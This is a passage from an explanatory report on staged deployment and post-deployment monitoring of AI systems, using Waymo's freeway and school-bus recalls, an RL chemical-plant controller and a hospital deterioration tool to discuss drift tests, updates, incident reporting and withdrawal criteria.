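Waymo spent much longer on its early stages. In January 2024 it announced that employees in Phoenix would start riding on freeways with no one at the wheel. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) cites millions of earlier freeway miles in cars and trucks with a specialist on board. Employees and their guests then took freeway rides for more than a year before the public could, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

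In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It extended its Bay Area service to San José the same day (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). It later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

The cars had trouble with closed lanes the following spring:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
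| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | It begins sending out new software |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to freeways |
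| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating domain to avoid closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans the cars from its freeways; Waymo halts freeway rides in all its markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

The dates up to June come from the company's filing with NHTSA. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Rivers counts eight incidents in the autumn, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three came three days after Waymo changed its operating domain.

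California banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after two incidents. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

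Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five markets on the day of the ban (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, though the recall has no final remedy yet.

Staging limited the harm. Because freeways were a separate part of the operating domain, Waymo could roll back freeway driving quickly, and its cars could keep carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but that was partly luck, since a car at freeway speed among road workers could easily have killed someone.

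The early stages were much less successful at finding the fault and keeping the cars off freeways until Waymo had fixed it. Waymo knew about the hazard at the launch, when one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that crashes there are more severe, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The early stages may have fallen short because Waymo measured its experience in miles. A car can drive many freeway miles without meeting a closed lane, so Waymo needed to count the closures its cars had met and handled correctly.

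The return to freeways in June looks like the weakest gate, because some cars were back on them nine days after the new software began to reach the fleet. Waymo also expanded its service area in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo may have tested the fix thoroughly in simulation or on closed roads during those weeks, but if so, the tests failed to catch at least one problem.

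The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long it would have taken to test a new fix in live operation. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, the full fleet would have to run for about two weeks without an incident to establish with 95% confidence that the fix had reduced the rate at all, and about 20 weeks to establish that it had cut the rate to a tenth. If only a tenth of the cars returned at first, both periods would be ten times as long. They would need to be longer still because several cars can drive into the same closure, so the incidents are not independent.

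Waymo can get evidence faster by sending cars with specialists on board to real closures every night. If the cars handled 300 closures in a row correctly, the failure rate would probably be below 1 in 100. A rate near 1 in 100 would still be too high for a fleet that meets closures every day, but the trial would expose a fix as poor as the June one seems to have been.

A written stop rule would also have helped in the autumn. In April and May, Waymo's safety committee met within a day or two of the largest clusters of incidents and restricted freeway driving. In November, the company first narrowed its operating domain and stopped completely only when California acted. If it had decided in June to take every car off the freeways after a second closed-lane incident, freeway service would probably have ended in October. A rule this strict would have been reasonable because the company had just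 recalled its cars for this failure and city streets were a safe alternative.

Waymo now has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways. Philip Koopman, who welcomed California's "firm hand", told the New York Times that freeways matter to the company mainly because they lead to airports, which offer much of the value it could still gain (quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). In California, at least, Waymo can no longer decide alone to resume freeway rides.

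### A chemical plant that reached full use

The AI controller at ENEOS Materials in Japan completed its staged deployment and stayed in use. It runs a distillation column, which separates a mixture of liquids by heating it. Conventional automatic control had not worked for this part of the process, so experienced operators adjusted the valves by hand. They had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

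Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns which ones lead to good results. Trying random valve settings on a real column would be dangerous, so the early training took place in a simulation of the plant. The controller then ran the real column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

The plant later shut down for scheduled maintenance. The shutdown was a natural gate, since equipment can behave differently after engineers clean it or replace parts. The trial then resumed with the same model and continued through the changing seasons. In March 2023, after almost a year of operation in total, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. They reported that product quality was stable and that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower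 than under manual control.

Those figures come from the companies that built and bought the system, and a comparison with earlier manual operation cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the supply of waste heat. The long run of stable operation is harder to attribute to other causes. The controller operated the valves directly from the first day of the live trial. Its site and task stayed the same, but as it ran for longer, it had to handle a wider range of weather and plant conditions.

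The column was also well suited to staged deployment. Its sensors measured the result of every adjustment, so engineers could tell whether the controller was working well without waiting months for a rare event. Operators who had run the column by hand were still in the control room and could take over. This trial is weaker evidence about a second plant, where the column, raw materials and operators would all be different. That plant's owner would need to start again with a simulation and a short trial.

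## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a tool in use

The sensors on a distillation column show within hours whether its controller still works well. A hospital that has put its deterioration tool on every ward gets slower and less direct evidence, so staff have to watch several signals:

| Signal | Example | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no recorded breathing rate | Within minutes | A change may not affect accuracy |
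| Outputs | Warnings per week | Same day | Sicker patients and a worse tool look alike |
| Overrides | Share of warnings that nurses dismiss | Same day | Nurses also dismiss correct warnings |
| Outcomes | Cardiac arrests, transfers to intensive care | Days to months | Treatment changes them |
| Near misses | A doctor happens to find a bleed the tool missed | When someone reports it | Many go unreported |

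*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on the subject. True outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running, so engineers watch for changes in its inputs and outputs. These changes are useful early warnings, but someone still has to find out whether they matter.

### Outcomes that warnings change

Outcomes can mislead even when they are known, because a warning that leads nurses to prevent a collapse also removes the evidence that the warning was right. Suppose 20 patients are heading for a collapse over ten days and the tool warns about 16 of them. If the nurses always come too late to prevent a collapse, the records show 20 collapses, 16 of them with a warning, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If the nurses prevent 12 of the 16, the records show 8 collapses, 4 with a warning, and sensitivity appears to be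 50%. Measured sensitivity falls further as the nurses prevent more of the collapses they are warned about. A hospital that withdrew the tool because of the 50% figure would lose a tool that was helping to prevent 12 collapses every ten days.

The number of collapses without a warning is a more dependable signal, because preventing collapses after a warning doesn't change it. The hospital should expect about four every ten days and investigate if that number rises.

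Staff can check whether the warnings still help by comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only the first triggers warnings. If 7% of the first group collapse and 12% of the second, the warnings are probably preventing some collapses, at least among borderline patients. Withholding warnings for a few randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but this is hard to justify once staff believe the tool works.

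### A drift test step by step

A simple test for drift uses only the number of warnings:

1. Over a period when the tool was working well, staff measure the share of assessments that led to a warning. For the hospital tool it is 6.5%.
2. At 700 assessments a week, they expect 700 × 0.065 = 45.5 warnings.
3. They calculate how much this number varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(700 × 0.065 × 0.935), or about 6.5.
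4. They set limits three standard deviations either side of the expected number, which allows 26 to 65 warnings a week.
5. If a week falls outside the limits, someone checks the data feed first, then whether the patients have changed, and then the model.

If nothing has changed, this test raises a false alarm in roughly one week in 400. Limits of two standard deviations would detect smaller changes but raise a false alarm in about one week in 22. If the hospital watches 20 independent signals, the narrower limits would produce at least one false alarm in about 60% of weeks, and staff would soon stop investigating. The wider limits would produce at least one in about 5% of weeks.

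The calculation treats every assessment as independent, but one very ill patient may set off a warning every day for a week. The number of warnings therefore varies more than the calculation predicts. The hospital can measure this variation from the log of its silent trial and widen the limits to match.

### Four years of drift at two hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models on older records from two German hospitals and ran them on the records of later years, as if the models had been in use. The models predicted sepsis, delirium and kidney injury. None of their AUCs changed significantly from year to year, but at the community hospital in Nürtingen the sepsis model produced more and more alerts:

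| Sepsis model, Nürtingen | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Cases with an alert | 11.86% | 13.12% | 14.65% | 17.17% |
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

In 2018 the model flagged about seven patients for every one with sepsis, and by 2021 it flagged about ten. The AUC barely reflects such a change because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If all the scores rise together, the ranking stays the same but more patients cross a fixed threshold.

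The rise began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it is probably linked to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. That can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, while its alert rate stayed at about 13%. An analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of usefulness at either hospital. However, this was a simulation on stored data, so no nurse had to answer the extra alerts.

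If warnings from the hospital tool suddenly rose by the same 45%, there would be about 66 a week, and the drift test would probably detect the change within two weeks. The test could miss a gradual rise, because an increase of 12% a year adds only five or six warnings a week, less than one standard deviation. If staff reset the expected number every January, the test might never raise an alarm. Staff should keep the original baseline. They should also compare yearly totals, because a 12% rise adds nearly 300 warnings over a year, about six times the standard deviation of the yearly total.

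There is less agreement on how to respond to an alarm than on how to raise one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring, but few standard thresholds for action or standard responses exist. Evidence from monitoring systems in routine use was sparse. Each hospital therefore has to write its own rules for who responds to an alarm, how quickly, and what they may switch off.

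### Every update is a new deployment

If the supplier retrains the model to correct drift, the hospital's earlier results with the tool only partly apply to the new version. The hospital should put that version through a shortened form of the original rollout.

The first step is a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault. The hospital keeps every serious past failure, such as the patient on beta-blockers and the swapped heart monitor, as a test case and runs each new version on them all. It also needs fresh variations on each case, because a supplier that knows the exact cases can fix those and nothing else. Next, the new version runs silently beside the old one on live data, and doctors review the patients on whom the two disagree. If it passes, the hospital introduces it on one ward first.

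*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates. When every update was installed directly, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. When updates went through checks, a silent run and gradual activation, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. The silent run revealed 40% of the regressions, which tests in an isolated environment had missed. A simulated arm is very different from a hospital ward, but the result supports running an update silently even after it has passed its offline tests.

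Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases in which an update went wrong after activation. It could fail in a hospital if, for example, the supplier changes the risk score from a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale and raises the alert threshold from 6 to 60, and the software then restores only the old model. The old model's scores stop at 10, so none can reach 60 and the warnings stop. A rollback therefore has to restore the model, its threshold and the code that prepares its data together.

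Software can start a rollback automatically if, for example, more than 5% of patients have no score for an hour, or if the number of warnings in a day exceeds a fixed limit. A needless rollback does little harm if the old version still works. Missed patients are too rare to trigger a rollback quickly, so a person has to keep watching for them.

The hospital also has to decide which of its earlier evidence still applies:

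| Change | Still counts | Needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Reliability of the data feed | Sensitivity, specificity, results for each patient group |
| New alert threshold | The model's ranking of patients | Nurses' workload and response times |
| New screen layout | The model's accuracy | Whether nurses notice and understand warnings |
| New heart monitors | Nurses' training | Missing, late or wrongly scaled data |

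### Change control plans

A medical device that needed new regulatory clearance for every retraining would rarely improve. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the new version meets the plan's criteria. The device must keep its intended use. Other changes follow the ordinary rules, which require a new submission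 for significant ones.

A plan for the deterioration tool might allow yearly retraining on recent records if sensitivity stays above 78% overall and above 70% for patients on beta-blockers. It could not allow a change from warning nurses to adjusting drug infusions.

This is a sensible compromise, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. The plan also protects patients only against the problems its criteria cover. If it has no criterion for patients on beta-blockers, a new version could do worse for them and still comply. A hospital should ask suppliers for the plan and for notice of each update, and still try each update on one ward first.

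### Waymo and the school buses

A routine software update helped cause one of Waymo's longest-running safety problems. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The company then changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, in software first released on 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed it.

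Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In Atlanta that month, a car pulled out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. The district found a series of violations that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

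| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to release a fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in steps |
| 20 November | Austin's school district, which has documented 19 violations, demands that Waymo stop driving in school-run hours; Waymo declines |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
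| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin school bus |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Five of the first 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because Waymo was still rolling them out to the fleet until 17 November. The district added five more violations to its count between 20 November and mid-January. Those are much stronger evidence, because every car had the updates by then.

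The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations in Atlanta between May and 11 November. Any that happened before the release had a different cause, and a fix for the new behaviour would probably not prevent more like them.

NHTSA opened the recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The two districts' published counts show the opposite, with about 25 violations up to 20 November and only a handful later. NHTSA presumably has reports that are not included in those counts.

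Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The lack of citations is real evidence of progress. Around the turn of the year, Austin was recording nearly one violation per school week. At that rate, Austin alone would have recorded well over a dozen in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. But someone has to review the video and decide to issue a citation, so some violations may have gone uncited. There may be few of these in Austin, where every school bus has cameras, and more elsewhere. The record since March is also better evidence about Waymo's later changes than about the November fix.

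### The test that the fix needed

Waymo says it validated the fix before releasing it. Its engineers had traced the problem to cars giving priority to getting out of a bus's way, and the main change stopped them from doing so. A better test would have checked that the car stays still until the bus has withdrawn its stop arm and turned off its lights, whatever might make it move.

The first test cases should have reconstructed every violation the two districts had on video. Engineers could then have varied the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the light and the behaviour of other traffic. The tests also needed to include the remote staff, because testing the driving software alone would have missed the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin on 12 January.

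In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The test was probably too small and too artificial. If each car met a bus every five minutes, there were 96 encounters. Cars that wrongly drove on once in every 200 encounters would have had a 62% chance of making no mistakes in the test. Waymo could have driven real school routes with specialists on board until its cars had handled several hundred stops, and asked the district each week for video of any new violations.

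Waymo also needed a better standard for judging whether its software was safe enough. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. This may be true, since Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But the district has seen fewer repeat offenders since it began issuing citations, while every car in Waymo's fleet can repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software.

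The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, more than eight hours of each school day. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend service, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead. When its cars drove into floodwater in 2026, Waymo restricted where they could go while it worked on a fix. Avoiding school buses would have lost Waymo far more business, because they are all over a city twice a day. Even so, once violations continued after 17 November, putting safety drivers in the cars during those hours would have been a reasonable precaution until the cars had a clean record.

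### What incident reports can show

NHTSA first learned of the problem from the media, partly because none of the known violations involved a crash. Its standing order on driverless cars requires companies to report crashes, so it did not cover cases in which a car passed a bus without hitting anyone. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those in which a car hits a pedestrian, within five days. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

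Under US rules, a medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. If a tool fails to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating and the patient dies, the staff may never suspect the tool, and then nobody files a report.

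The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within ten if someone dies. The 2024 law set this requirement to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Providers will mostly report injuries from AI medical devices under the EU's existing device rules, because for those devices the act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

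Even a prompt report seldom establishes that AI caused the problem. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI-assisted surgical devices, including TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 the FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured. The increase deserves investigation, but surgeons may have used the system more often, and a report may reflect a surgeon's error or a fault in the conventional tracking equipment. Integra LifeSciences, which now sells TruDi, argues that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

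Investigators could often settle such disputes if they had the software version, the exact inputs, the output and a recording of what the surgeon saw. They could then run the same inputs through the version without AI and check whether the displayed position changed. The hospital should store the same kinds of information for every score its tool produces, because after a death it may be too late to reconstruct what the nurse saw.

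### When to withdraw a tool

Withdrawal can mean narrowing a tool's use, switching it off for a time or retiring it for good. The hospital should write down the criteria for each while it is still satisfied with the tool:

| Response | When |
|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Failures cluster in a group that staff can recognise, such as patients on beta-blockers |
| Switch off at once | Scores may belong to the wrong patient, or staff cannot tell whether the tool is running |
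| Switch off until fixed | Nurses can no longer answer the warnings in time |
| Retire | Over a year, the tool finds no more deteriorating patients than the points score does, or the supplier misses an agreed deadline for fixing a serious fault |

An organisation may have to switch a tool off because it produces more alerts than staff can handle. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention a hospital that switched off its sepsis model during the Covid-19 pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, since many patients were very ill, but correct alerts don't help if nobody has time to respond to them.

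Comparing the tool with the points score requires a year of data because the difference may be small. About 730 patients deteriorate in a year, which is enough to measure the tool's sensitivity to within about three percentage points. If the tool still catches 80% of them and the points score catches 70%, the difference will be clear. The hospital can compare the two only if nurses keep recording the points score, which also keeps them practised at using it.

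A fallback works only if the hospital has enough staff as well as the skills to use it. If the hospital has cut its night shift since adopting the tool, it should work out how many nurses each ward would need without the tool and plan where to find them at short notice. New nurses should learn the points score before they see the tool's warnings, because they have never worked without the tool.

Retiring a tool can also harm patients, so unless the tool is dangerous, the hospital should switch it off on one ward first. For the first few weeks, the tool can keep running silently there while a senior nurse checks its log for patients the ward has missed.
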